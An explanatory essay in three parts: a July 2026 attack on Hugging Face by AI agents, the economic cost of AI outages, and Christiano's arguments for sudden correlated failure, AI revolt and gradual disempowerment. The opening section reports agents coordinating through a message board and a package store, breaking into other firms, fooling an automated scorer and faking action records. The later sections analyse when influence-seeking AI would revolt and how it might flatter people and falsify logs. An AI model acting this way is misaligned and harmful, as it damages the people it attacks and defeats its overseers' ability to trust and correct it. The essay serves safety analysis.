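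Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, although they came from the same few models. Identical weights therefore did not make every copy misbehave, but nearly all the copies that met the same temptation gave in. Human organisations get some protection from the differences between their members. If 1,200 employees learned of a crime and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it is about one in 170,000. In their search, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Some of those agents saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

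Removing the message board did not stop the behaviour either. Agents had already used the package store to communicate in June, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. New agents started work on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some had found a way to communicate again. Whatever caused this was in the weights or the tests, which OpenAI had not changed.

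The scale of the incident also made it hard to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had six days to go through more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

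The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th.

The behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get.

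This is some evidence against Hubinger's prediction, since copies of one model misbehaved together, failed to achieve their goals and caused obvious harm. But he was thinking of systems that hide their goals from people until they can win. These agents worked hard to fool an automated scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of their actions, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid human attention. A model that did try to avoid it might leave less evidence for investigators to find.

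OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

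## What an economy loses when AI stops

Businesses have to manage without some of their AI for a while when a data centre loses power, a government withdraws a model or a company shuts down agents that have started attacking other companies. The amount businesses spend on the lost AI is a reasonable estimate of the cost to the economy when the loss is small, but it can be far too low when the loss is large. For example, if AI services make up 1% of an economy's spending, losing all of them could cost much more than 1% of output.

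### Why spending is a poor guide

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that the guess works for small losses in an economy with efficient markets. His theorem amounts to this:

lost output ≈ input's share of spending × fraction of the input lost

The theorem works because firms buy an input until the last unit is only just worth its price. When they lose a little of it, they give up the least valuable uses first, which were worth about what they paid. An insurer that loses 1% of its AI capacity can stop using AI to tidy up internal emails. If it loses 90%, it also has to give up uses that were worth far more than it paid.

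Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show how the rule fails for large shocks to inputs that are hard to replace. They estimate that allowing for this almost triples the effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. This helps explain why, as Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out, rapid rises in the oil price came before almost all US recessions, although the oil sector looks too small to have mattered that much.

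The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose an economy's output Y depends on AI services, A, and on everything else, X:

Y = 1/(0.95/X + 0.05/A)

X and A both start at 1, so output is also 1, and AI accounts for 5% of spending. If half the AI stops, the bottom of the fraction rises from 1 to 1.05 and output falls by 4.8%. The simple rule predicts 2.5%. If 90% of the AI stops, the bottom rises to 1.45 and output falls by 31%, while the simple rule predicts 4.5%.

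The gap arises because AI becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce. With only a tenth of the AI left, one more unit would add about 48 times as much output as it did at the start. If AI were priced to match, it would account for 34% of spending, but the simple rule still uses the original 5%.

The result depends heavily on how easily firms can replace AI with other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.5 in the example. This means that if AI becomes 10% more expensive relative to everything else, firms use about 5% less of it relative to everything else. For other values of σ, the formula becomes

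Y = (0.95Xʳ + 0.05Aʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if half the AI stops | Output lost if 90% stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (very hard to replace) | 13.1% | 78.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Perfect substitutes (the simple rule) | 2.5% | 4.5% |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. A 5% share is well above what any country spends on AI services today. With a share of 0.5% and an elasticity of 0.5, losing 90% of the AI would reduce output by 4.3%, still nearly ten times the loss under the simple rule. The true elasticity is unknown. Nearly every provider would also have to fail at once for the economy to lose 90% of its AI. In the original example, losing one provider that supplies 40% of AI services would reduce output by 3.2%.

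The formula could also underestimate the loss, because it holds everything else constant. If an AI failure stops a company's orders from coming in, its warehouse staff have nothing to pack.

Spending on AI can fall while dependence on it stays the same. If competition halves the price of a request and firms keep making as many as before, they spend half as much but need the AI just as badly.

### Hours, days and weeks

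A short outage mostly delays work. Suppose an insurer's claims system can handle 20% more claims than it normally receives. It clears the backlog from a two-hour outage in ten hours, and the insurer settles as many claims that year as it would have without the outage. After a two-week outage, the same system needs ten weeks to catch up, and by then some customers will have moved to another insurer. A few tasks cannot wait even a minute, such as checking a card payment for fraud while the customer stands at the till.

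Weeks without payments or deliveries would cause permanent losses. If a shop cannot take payments, it will soon be unable to pay its suppliers, and they will be unable to pay their staff. Food spoils in warehouses if nobody can schedule the lorries. A company with three weeks' cash survives a two-week stoppage but may go bankrupt during a four-week one, and restoring the AI does not bring it back. Doubling the length of a stoppage can therefore much more than double the harm.

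But firms can also find more substitutes for AI as the stoppage goes on, so the elasticity in the table rises. In the first hour a firm has only the people on shift, but within a few weeks it might bring back former employees, set up an open-weight model or return to its old software. The outcome depends on whether these replacements arrive before the cash and stocks run out. If output did fall by 31%, the economy would lose 0.6% of a year's output each week, before counting any output made up later.

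So far AI outages have been short. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of incidents at 30 AI and cloud companies since January 2025. It includes 709 disruptions of between an hour and a day that affected software developers using AI models and lasted 3.6 hours on average. Cyber insurance typically starts to cover lost business only after 8 to 12 hours, according to Zywave's *AWS Outage Could Be a Moderate Loss for Insurers and Reinsurers* (2025), so the average disruption would not have led to a claim.

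### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

The longest natural experiment began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April, which let economists compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and four after it. On an average day, 23% of them did some productive work on GitHub. The ban did not change this figure significantly, although the margin of error runs from a 4% fall to a 9% rise.

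Less experienced Italian programmers, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky identified by their newer accounts, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. But Italian programmers as a whole became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug or dealing with a request.

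*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of the paper, reported a more dramatic result. Programmers who belonged to an organisation were half as likely to release software for two working days, and then the rate recovered. The 2024 paper replaces that version and measures output more broadly, so the 50% figure deserves little weight.

A second study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), did find an overall effect. It tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and counted new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. It estimates that access to ChatGPT raised output by 6.4%, so losing it would cut output by about 6%. Italian users averaged about six of these actions a week, so the loss comes to roughly one and a half actions per user over the four-week ban. They may have made up some of it later, since they started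 9.9% more new projects after the ban ended.

The two studies are compatible, because a programmer who makes four changes in a day instead of five still counts as active. *Beyond Code* also covers the whole ban, while Kreitmeir and Raschky's study ends before Easter.

Neither result is strong evidence of what a real AI stoppage would do today. ChatGPT was four months old, so few businesses can have reorganised around it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Many people also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Italian searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country but would not help during a real outage.

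### Traders during outages

The effects of an outage show up sooner in stock trading, because exchanges record activity minute by minute. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied ChatGPT outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* Volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where two of the three work. The effect was stronger for companies with fresh news, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

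A 6% fall in trading does not mean that output fell by 6%, because many investors could trade an hour later. Prices also moved less during the outages. But Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run, so a long outage might lead investors to put money into worse companies. Eight short outages cannot show how large that effect would be.

Wu's more recent study separates two ways of depending on AI. It covers traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain, who write bots for strategies such as profiting from small price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new bot and every trade the bot makes. Wu compared these records with the registry of outages. The table shows how many accounts released a new bot around an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, relative to the usual number.

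| | Accounts releasing a new bot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 67% | 49–92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57–117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51–86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90–169% |

Wu suggests that the disruption delays the final testing of bots due that day and the writing of bots due two days later. By the third day, traders had made up about a quarter of the shortfall. Over the four days, releases were down by 15%, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 31%. Traders may have caught up further after that. For a disruption of average length, the same model implies a first-day drop of about 17%.

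Bots that traders had already released made 99% of their usual number of arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences, during outages. The bots are ordinary programs that have to act within milliseconds, and a request to an AI model takes seconds, so the traders use AI to write the bots but not to run them.

The one exception was liquidations, in which some bots repay the debts of borrowers whose collateral has lost value and take the collateral at a discount. Liquidations ran at about half their usual rate in Wu's larger sample, where the margin of error is wide enough to include no change, and at a quarter in a smaller one. They come in bursts when prices fall, so the timing could be chance. Wu tested several explanations but left the question unresolved.

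It is also odd that the same traders released other kinds of program at nearly their usual rate, since they could presumably use AI for those too. Wu takes this as evidence that the AI outage was to blame, because a general slowdown would have affected all their releases. Perhaps most of the other programs were routine and needed no new code. Wu cannot check, because the blockchain doesn't show who uses AI.

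If the main result is right, an economy that uses AI to write its software is less fragile than one that uses AI to do the work directly. When the AI stops, a company with AI-written claims software can still settle claims but gets no new features for a while, whereas a company whose agent consults a model about every claim stops settling them.

### When AI does the work itself

In most of these studies, AI was helping people who could carry on without it, and some of them kept part of the benefit when it stopped. Wu cites research on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they still worked faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

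When an AI agent works alone, no one gains experience from doing the work. Suppose ten claims handlers each decide 100 claims a day, and an AI assistant raises that to 130. If the assistant stops, the total falls from 1,300 to 1,000, a drop of 23%. Suppose instead that the insurer keeps two handlers for difficult cases and an agent decides the rest, with the total still at 1,300. If the agent stops, the two handlers can decide perhaps 200 claims, a drop of 85%. The real drop could be larger, because the handlers may be out of practice with simple claims. An automatic switch to a second provider would avoid the loss as long as that provider was still working.

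Some evidence suggests that dependence has grown since the Italian ban. The 2026 paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including records of their AI use. With tools up to and including autonomous coding agents, developers made 180% more code changes but only 30% more releases of finished software. If they lost the tools and went back to their old pace, code changes would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. Both falls are much larger than the fall of about 6% in Italy. Because releases would fall much less than code changes, studies that count code changes may exaggerate how much an outage reduces the output of finished software.

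This loss has become harder to measure because many developers no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026) found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. It then started a new experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number of people declined to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. METR concluded that its results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI, since those who gain most are the most likely to refuse. For the same reason, any study that relies on volunteers to give up AI will tend to underestimate the loss from an outage.

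The outages in these studies also left most of the economy working. A programmer who lost ChatGPT in 2023 could still pay for lunch, and her company's customers could still place orders. If AI agents also handled payments and orders, an outage would cut each business off from its own AI and its suppliers at the same time.

### What insurers and governments have estimated

Neither insurers nor governments appear to have published an estimate of what a long AI outage would cost. According to the insurance news service Artemis, CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, argued in April 2026 that this kind of analysis would become "increasingly necessary" if AI turns from an aid into core operational infrastructure. CyberCube also suggested that a firm's losses may come to depend more on its ability to recover than on its ability to prevent an attack.

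The estimates below are for other disasters. They come from Salivio's *UK firms face major cloud outage risk, report says* (2026), Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the British technology trade body techUK, and the London insurance market Lloyd's.

| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Amazon's Dublin cloud region fails for 24 hours | £1 billion in revenue at UK firms |
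| Amazon's Northern Virginia region fails for 24 hours | £650 million in revenue at UK firms |
| A cyberattack disrupts Britain's railways for a week | £1.8 billion |
| A cyberattack hits a major global payment system | $3.5 trillion over five years |
| A severe AI event of unspecified type | About $100 billion in direct losses |

The cloud estimates are the most useful comparison because AI services run in the same kind of data centre. They come from a July 2026 report by the insurance company Parametrix and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses large cyber events. £1 billion is about an eighth of Britain's daily output of roughly £8 billion. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a shop that loses a sale keeps the goods.

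The report counts only direct losses at the firms that use the cloud. The centre's chief executive, Will Mayes, said in CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns* that the true figure would probably be significantly higher if it included the effects on those firms' customers. But a cloud failure also takes down websites and databases, most of which would keep running if only the AI stopped today.

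According to Computer Weekly, the cloud report found that 11% of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions, or 64% when weighted by revenue. (Parametrix's announcement says that more than 60% of companies are dependent, which seems to be the weighted figure.) An AI outage that affected few firms could still do a lot of damage if they were the largest ones.

The payments scenario, which Lloyd's developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, is closer to the economy-wide breakdown that worries AI researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, depending on severity. The average of $3.5 trillion is so close to the bottom of the range that the modellers must have given the most extreme case a weight below 10%. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so even a loss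 of $16 trillion over five years is only about 3% of output in that period. If most of the loss came in the first year, it would be a deep recession, but the economy would recover.

The rail and AI figures are less helpful. The UK government's *Economic impact of a systemic cyber incident rail sector scenario* describes a reasonable worst case and calls its results indicative. The $100 billion figure for AI comes from a report by AIUC, an AI insurance company, which presents it as a risk scenario, not a forecast, and the scenario isn't specifically about an outage. The report says wider costs could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover and businesses cut back on AI.

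Losses are hard to measure even after an outage. CyberCube estimated that Amazon's cloud failure of October 2025 affected over 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, an association of insurance statisticians. The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, estimates that insurers cover only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. If that percentage applied here, the total loss would be between about $4 billion and $58 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because the 1% reflects many small firms with no insurance, and Amazon's larger customers are likely to be better insured.

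Multiplying these figures does not give the cost of a long AI outage. At £1 billion a day, two weeks without the Dublin region would cost British firms £14 billion in revenue, or about 0.5% of a year's output. But many customers place their postponed orders after a one-day outage, whereas after two weeks many will have bought elsewhere and some of their former suppliers may have closed.

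## The argument for sudden failure without recovery

All these estimates assume that the service eventually returns and that the economy then recovers. Some AI safety researchers fear a failure after which neither would happen. The best-known argument for this comes from Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and later worked at the Alignment Research Center. He made it in the second part of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He did not set it out formally, but it rests on five premises:

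1. Society comes to depend on automated systems, including in companies, law enforcement and the armed forces.
2. Some of these systems seek influence, and they behave well for as long as that is the best way to gain more of it.
3. A local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, puts some systems in conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail.
4. Their failures make the disturbance worse, so more systems fail, and frightened people make mistakes of their own.
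5. People cannot restore order without the machines' help.

Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together and each failure makes the others more likely. As dependence on these systems grows, there may be years when people could recover from a breakdown in peacetime but not during a war. He therefore thinks the first breakdown without recovery would probably happen during a war or some other emergency.

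Dependence would also be hard to reverse. Daniel Filan (2021), who hosts an AI safety podcast, asked Christiano why people could not take the work back. Christiano answered that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people have nothing comparable to switch to. He added that if 10 billion people shared the world with 100 billion AI systems of human ability, those systems could stop people from switching.

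The second premise needs the most explanation. A system that wants influence, and understands that good scores in training will bring it wider use, will try to score well, so its scores will look like those of a system that wants to do its job. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. He is worried because many aims would give a system a reason to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right aim before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

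One commenter objected by citing an AI that learned to steer a boat in a video game. Its score came from collecting power-ups, so it collected them and never finished the race properly. The commenter argued that if influence were the best route to power-ups, the AI should have finished the race to please its developers, who could then have left it running. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried that influence-seeking patterns could arise by chance during training and then spread because they are good at spreading. He was less worried about a system working out that influence would serve its assigned goal. The boat example is weak evidence either way because the AI, unlike many of today's models, did not detect that anyone was testing it.

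### What recovery requires

A failure is recoverable if people can afterwards restore essential services and regain control of them. For example, a power grid has not fully recovered if the electricity is back on but its engineers can no longer overrule its software.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put this in terms of probability. They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the loss of any ability to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation, and the loss of any real influence over its future. Their measure of recoverability, Q, is the chance that people avoid all three after a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation. If p is the chance of such a catastrophe, then

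chance of a catastrophe with a permanent outcome = p × (1 − Q)

If p is 10% and Q is 90%, the chance of a permanent outcome is 1%. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either number. They also point out that Q can fall while the world becomes safer. In this example, there is a 9% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 1% chance of a permanent one. If new safeguards prevent half of the recoverable catastrophes and a fifth of the permanent ones, the chance of a permanent outcome falls to 0.8%, but Q also falls, to 85%, because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average.

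Permanence is also hard to establish. A collapsed economy that has not recovered after ten years may still recover later, so anyone who claims it never will has to explain why no route to recovery remains.

Recovery takes several abilities at once. Suppose the software that balances a country's electricity grid starts cutting off the wrong towns. Engineers have to notice, trace the problem to the software, get permission to stop it, disconnect it, and run the grid some other way in the meantime. They also have to coordinate, and a country with enough engineers, fuel and spare parts can still fail to bring them together if its phones are down. The phone network needs electricity, and the crews repairing the grid need phones, so each failure can delay the repair of the other.

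### An accident or a revolt

Christiano's essay mixes two explanations of sudden failure. In the first, unfamiliar conditions set off a chain of failures among brittle systems, whether or not any of them seeks influence. In the second, misaligned systems stop cooperating because they detect that people can no longer recover. Until then, good behaviour earns them influence and bad behaviour risks a shutdown. Once people can no longer shut them down, the systems give more weight to who will be in control after the catastrophe.

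| Premise | Does the accidental version need it? | Does the strategic version need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependence on automated systems | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Influence-seeking systems | No | Yes |
| 3. A local shock | Yes | No, but a shock offers an opportunity |
| 4. Failures that compound | Yes, unless one cause stops everything at once | No, if enough systems act together |
| 5. People cannot restore order | Yes, even though nothing resists them | Yes, because the systems resist them |

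A simple model shows how a shock could turn a small accident into a large one. Suppose each failing system causes m others to fail, on average. If m is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) failures in total: two if m is 0.5, and ten if m is 0.9. If m is above 1, the chain may keep growing until no systems are left to fail. Some chains still end early by chance, including about four in five when m is 1.1. A war that occupies repair crews and uses up spare capacity could raise m from 0.5 to 1.1. A fault that would have stopped two systems on average in peacetime would then have nearly a one-in-five chance of stopping a large part of the economy.

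*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, gives the example of a food supply that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics, so that a failure in one can spread to the others. It adds that technical uniformity makes these chains of failure worse, and that using AI to optimise a system can erode its resilience. Optimisation might, for example, remove a spare lorry that is idle most weeks but needed when another breaks down.

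Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 study in which Buldyrev and colleagues modelled networks that depend on each other, such as power and communications. In the model, failures could cascade back and forth between the networks, which made the combined system more fragile than either network alone. But Sienicki and Sienicki caution that such models do not establish how real infrastructure would behave, let alone that people could never rebuild it.

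The main weakness of the accidental version is that broken machines do not stop anyone from repairing or replacing them. For the collapse to be permanent, it would have to kill so many people, or destroy so much knowledge and equipment, that the survivors could not rebuild even without opposition. A long loss of food and power could kill a very large number of people, but it is much harder to see why nobody would ever restore either. Christiano says the key difference from ordinary accidents is that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people could probably not get rid of them. The accidental version has no such systems, so people could probably recover from it, though it could still be a terrible disaster.

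When Christiano presented the argument again in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), an audience member said this kind of dependence is nothing new, since a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed now. Christiano found that plausible, but replied that he was talking about a particular class of AI systems that people had trained in a similar way. The striking claim, he said, was that such systems might want to take over. If they did, they might choose when to fail, which a power grid cannot do.

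### When a revolt would pay

A misaligned system that seeks influence can either cooperate or revolt. Let V be the influence it expects if it keeps cooperating, and W the influence it would have after a successful revolt. If it loses everything when a revolt fails, revolting gives it more expected influence once the chance of success exceeds V/W. If V is 10 and W is 50, for example, the threshold is 20%. While people could easily recover from a revolt, the chance of success might be 2%, so the system cooperates. As people become more dependent on the system, the chance rises past 20% and the system revolts, although its aims have not changed. Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence of what it would do later.

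Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a good objection in the comments on *What failure looks like*. The systems with the most influence have the most to lose, so they have reason to police the others and help prevent a catastrophe. With V at 40 instead of 10, a system needs an 80% chance of success. Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once. The world might not recover from that, but this does not make it likely, because the leaders would need some strong way to coordinate.

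Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that V would be lower if the systems expected people to take their influence back eventually. W would be higher if the systems could seize people's property during the chaos, or if desperate people would hand them more power to deal with it. He also doubted that the systems would need much coordination. In China's Warlord Era, in the early twentieth century, many military commanders seized power for themselves without any strong agreement to do so. He thought leaders of rich democracies refrain from coups mainly because they would gain little.

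Ngo replied that everything depends on whether enough systems could act together while the rest opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has today, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He expected AI systems to cross that threshold at some point if alignment remained unsolved, but was quite uncertain. He said it would depend on, among other things, what share of powerful systems were mostly aligned and whether attack or defence had the advantage.

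A shock such as a war would make it easier for AI systems to coordinate, because every system could see it begin and treat it as a signal to act. Similar systems may also find it easier to cooperate, as Hubinger argued and as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed on a small scale. Whether a system acts depends partly on what it expects the others to do, and a copy can guess this from what it would do itself.

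Christiano also described a revolt by AI systems that pursue only high scores. Such a system might start by flattering the people who judge its work, then write false logs to hide its errors. If people catch it and lower its score, it may learn to stop cheating or to cheat only where nobody will notice. People would rely mostly on other AI systems to catch the cheating, and those might have the same incentive. If all such systems took control together, nobody could lower their scores again. Christiano thought that if this problem was real, experiments would probably give clear evidence in advance. That makes this kind of revolt easier to prepare for than one in which no system misbehaves until the end.

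### What centralisation adds and removes

Christiano's argument assumes that many organisations use AI, but not that they all get it from one provider. In the world he described in 2023, AI systems run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and would fight any war, all before anything goes badly wrong. He says that very fast progress would make such wide use less likely, because the failure could then happen inside an AI company before its systems had spread. Wide use does not require many suppliers, because a million businesses could give their work to agents that all run on the same weights.

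If all the agents ran on one model, the accidental version of sudden failure would no longer need a chain of failures. A bad update or a wartime shutdown order could stop them all at once. The strategic version would also be simpler, since copies of one model may not need to negotiate with each other.

Centralisation also leaves a misaligned system fewer places to survive. Suppose a dangerous model runs at 1,000 separate organisations, and each has an independent 99% chance of removing it completely. The chance that all of them succeed is about one in 23,000. If the model runs only on one provider's servers, and that provider is equally reliable, the chance of complete removal is 99%. A surviving copy at one small firm would have far less power than a copy at the main provider, but it might be able to spread again.

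The provider's advantage depends on being able to use the off switch. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a shutdown works if people can identify the danger in time, reach the machines responsible and stop them without creating a greater hazard. Central servers make the machines easier to reach, but if hospitals and food suppliers need the same model, stopping it may create that greater hazard. The provider may also be unable to reach every machine responsible, because an agent that can break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, may not stay on the provider's servers.

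People also need separate places that survive the failure. In a discussion with Christiano in the essay's comments, Carl Shulman imagined a future in which the United States and China lose control of their AI systems, including robot armies, while Japan keeps control of its own. People could then still bargain, defend themselves or rebuild from Japan. But if Japan used the same models as the United States, it would probably lose control at the same time.

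A misaligned system with only a few data centres would also need electricity, cooling and eventually new chips. A breakdown bad enough to leave people helpless would probably cut off all three, unless AI systems could run power stations and factories without human workers. Besides influence over software, the strategic version of the argument therefore requires either a breakdown that spares these supplies or enough robots to maintain them. In Christiano's 2023 scenario, AI systems design and operate robots, but robots are still far from being able to run an economy without people.

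### Why people might recover anyway

Economies have recovered from enormous shocks. Bombing destroyed much of urban Germany and Japan in the Second World War, yet West Germany and Japan were among the world's largest economies by the end of the 1960s. Sienicki and Sienicki reply that past recoveries do not guarantee future ones, but it matters more that the survivors still knew how to run factories and railways and that the occupying powers eventually supported the rebuilding. After a strategic failure, the most capable systems left would be working against recovery. History is therefore strong evidence that an economy could recover from an accidental failure, unless people have forgotten how to do the work, but weak evidence that it could recover from a strategic one.

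Another objection is that small failures should prompt repairs long before a large one, just as people made aviation, medicine and nuclear power safer by learning from accidents. Christiano expects some small failures to be quite dramatic. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist attempts to switch it off. But he argues that reducing dependence on AI may be so expensive that people will do it only after a clear warning, and that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

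This reply works only if the repairs leave the underlying problem in place. The lack of larger failures is good news if developers find out why a system misbehaved and correct its aims, but if they only punish the misbehaviour they catch, the remaining systems may be the ones that hide it best. The most dangerous repairs are those that work on today's systems but stop working on more capable ones. If repairs never worked, repeated accidents would probably persuade people to stop using the technology. There has already been at least one medium-sized warning, the attack on Hugging Face.

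Later classifications of AI takeover scenarios treat Christiano's as slow, with abilities growing over years instead of overnight. Anyone proposing a slow scenario has to explain why people keep handing over work to systems that have already caused harm. Governments have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, but most kept burning fossil fuels for decades after scientists warned them about the climate. Like fossil fuels, influence-seeking systems would bring immediate profits and delayed harm, since they would be useful until they revolted. Competition would make it harder to stop using them, because a company or country that gave up AI on its own would fall behind.

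Essential services can often run by hand, but they have no fully manual mode if their crews navigate with an AI system or keep their only instructions in one. In December 2015, hackers cut off the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening switches remotely. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored supply within about six hours. They could do this because the manual switches still existed and they knew how to use them.

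Christiano says that people without AI could hardly cope with such a breakdown unless they had made a large effort to reduce their dependence beforehand. That may be too pessimistic if the breakdown is accidental, because people would only have to keep enough water, food, power and communications going to repair the rest. In 2023 Christiano thought people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning turned against them at once. AI has become much more capable since then. But if other businesses resemble the financial firms in the UK survey, few yet let agents work with little human involvement, so the first premise is still far from true.

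Finally, people have soldiers and police, and can cut a data centre's power cable. Shulman complained that Christiano's essay left readers thinking its scenario involved no robot armies. He argued that in a future where AI does most of the work, any army that matters would be automated, and AI would end up controlling the means of force. Christiano agreed that by "influence" he meant control of the military too. But he expected failure to come before robots could defeat a united humanity, since "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He worried that talk of armies would make people see unity as a solution, when it would only buy time.

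Shulman's point suggests a practical test. A revolt by software is probably recoverable as long as the people who guard and power the data centres take their orders from other people and can carry them out without AI. Ngo became less convinced by the essay when he reread it, partly because it offers no such test. He asked whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for a failure to be irrecoverable, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

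The test might not show a problem until it was too late. Christiano describes a nonviolent version in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same systems. In his interview with Filan, he said violent conflict was more likely if people fought hard to regain control. By default, he expected them not to try very hard, and to understand less and less of what was going on.

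## The argument for gradual loss of the ability to do without AI

People could lose control in this way without any breakdown or revolt. Every AI system could keep working while people slowly lost the ability to manage without it, through thousands of decisions that each looked sensible. The argument has four premises:

1. Handing a piece of work to AI is cheap and makes sense for the organisation that does it.
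2. The staff, skills and procedures that could replace the AI cost money to keep, and they decay if nobody uses them.
3. Organisations that drop them can undercut those that keep them.
4. The cost of stopping therefore rises, until nobody with the power to stop can afford to.

The failure here is the dependence itself. An outage would expose it, but it would exist without one.

Suppose an insurer pays £400,000 a year to employ eight claims handlers who can work without AI. It expects to lose AI for a month once every 25 years, which would cost it £5 million without the handlers. That averages £200,000 a year, so the insurer saves money by letting them go. Once every insurer has done the same, nobody can hire experienced handlers in an emergency, and the same outage might cost the insurer £15 million, or £600,000 a year. Employing handlers would then save £200,000 a year on average, but the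 insurer would have to train new ones. If that costs £2 million, it would take ten years to recover the money, and a manager judged on this year's results is unlikely to start.

Skills can disappear through ordinary staff turnover even if nobody forgets anything. If 10% of a company's staff leave each year and their replacements learn only to work with AI, 35% of the staff will still know how to work without it after ten years and 12% after twenty.

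The decline can begin before the AI arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. A student has less reason to study translation if she expects AI to take it over, and an agency has less reason to train her. Good translators then become scarce, which makes AI more attractive.

These premises establish only that stopping becomes expensive. Whether that is a disaster depends on what the AI is doing in the meantime.

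### Getting what people can measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that trial and error works well when people can measure success quickly. A campaign can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Police forces, for example, would get better at reducing reported crime without necessarily preventing more crime.

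At first people could correct the measures that AI was aiming at. If a police force's AI reduced reported crime by making crimes harder to report, the government could survey victims instead. But Christiano thinks the corrections would eventually become too complicated for people to design. AI would have to design them, and it would also be aiming at a measurable stand-in. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

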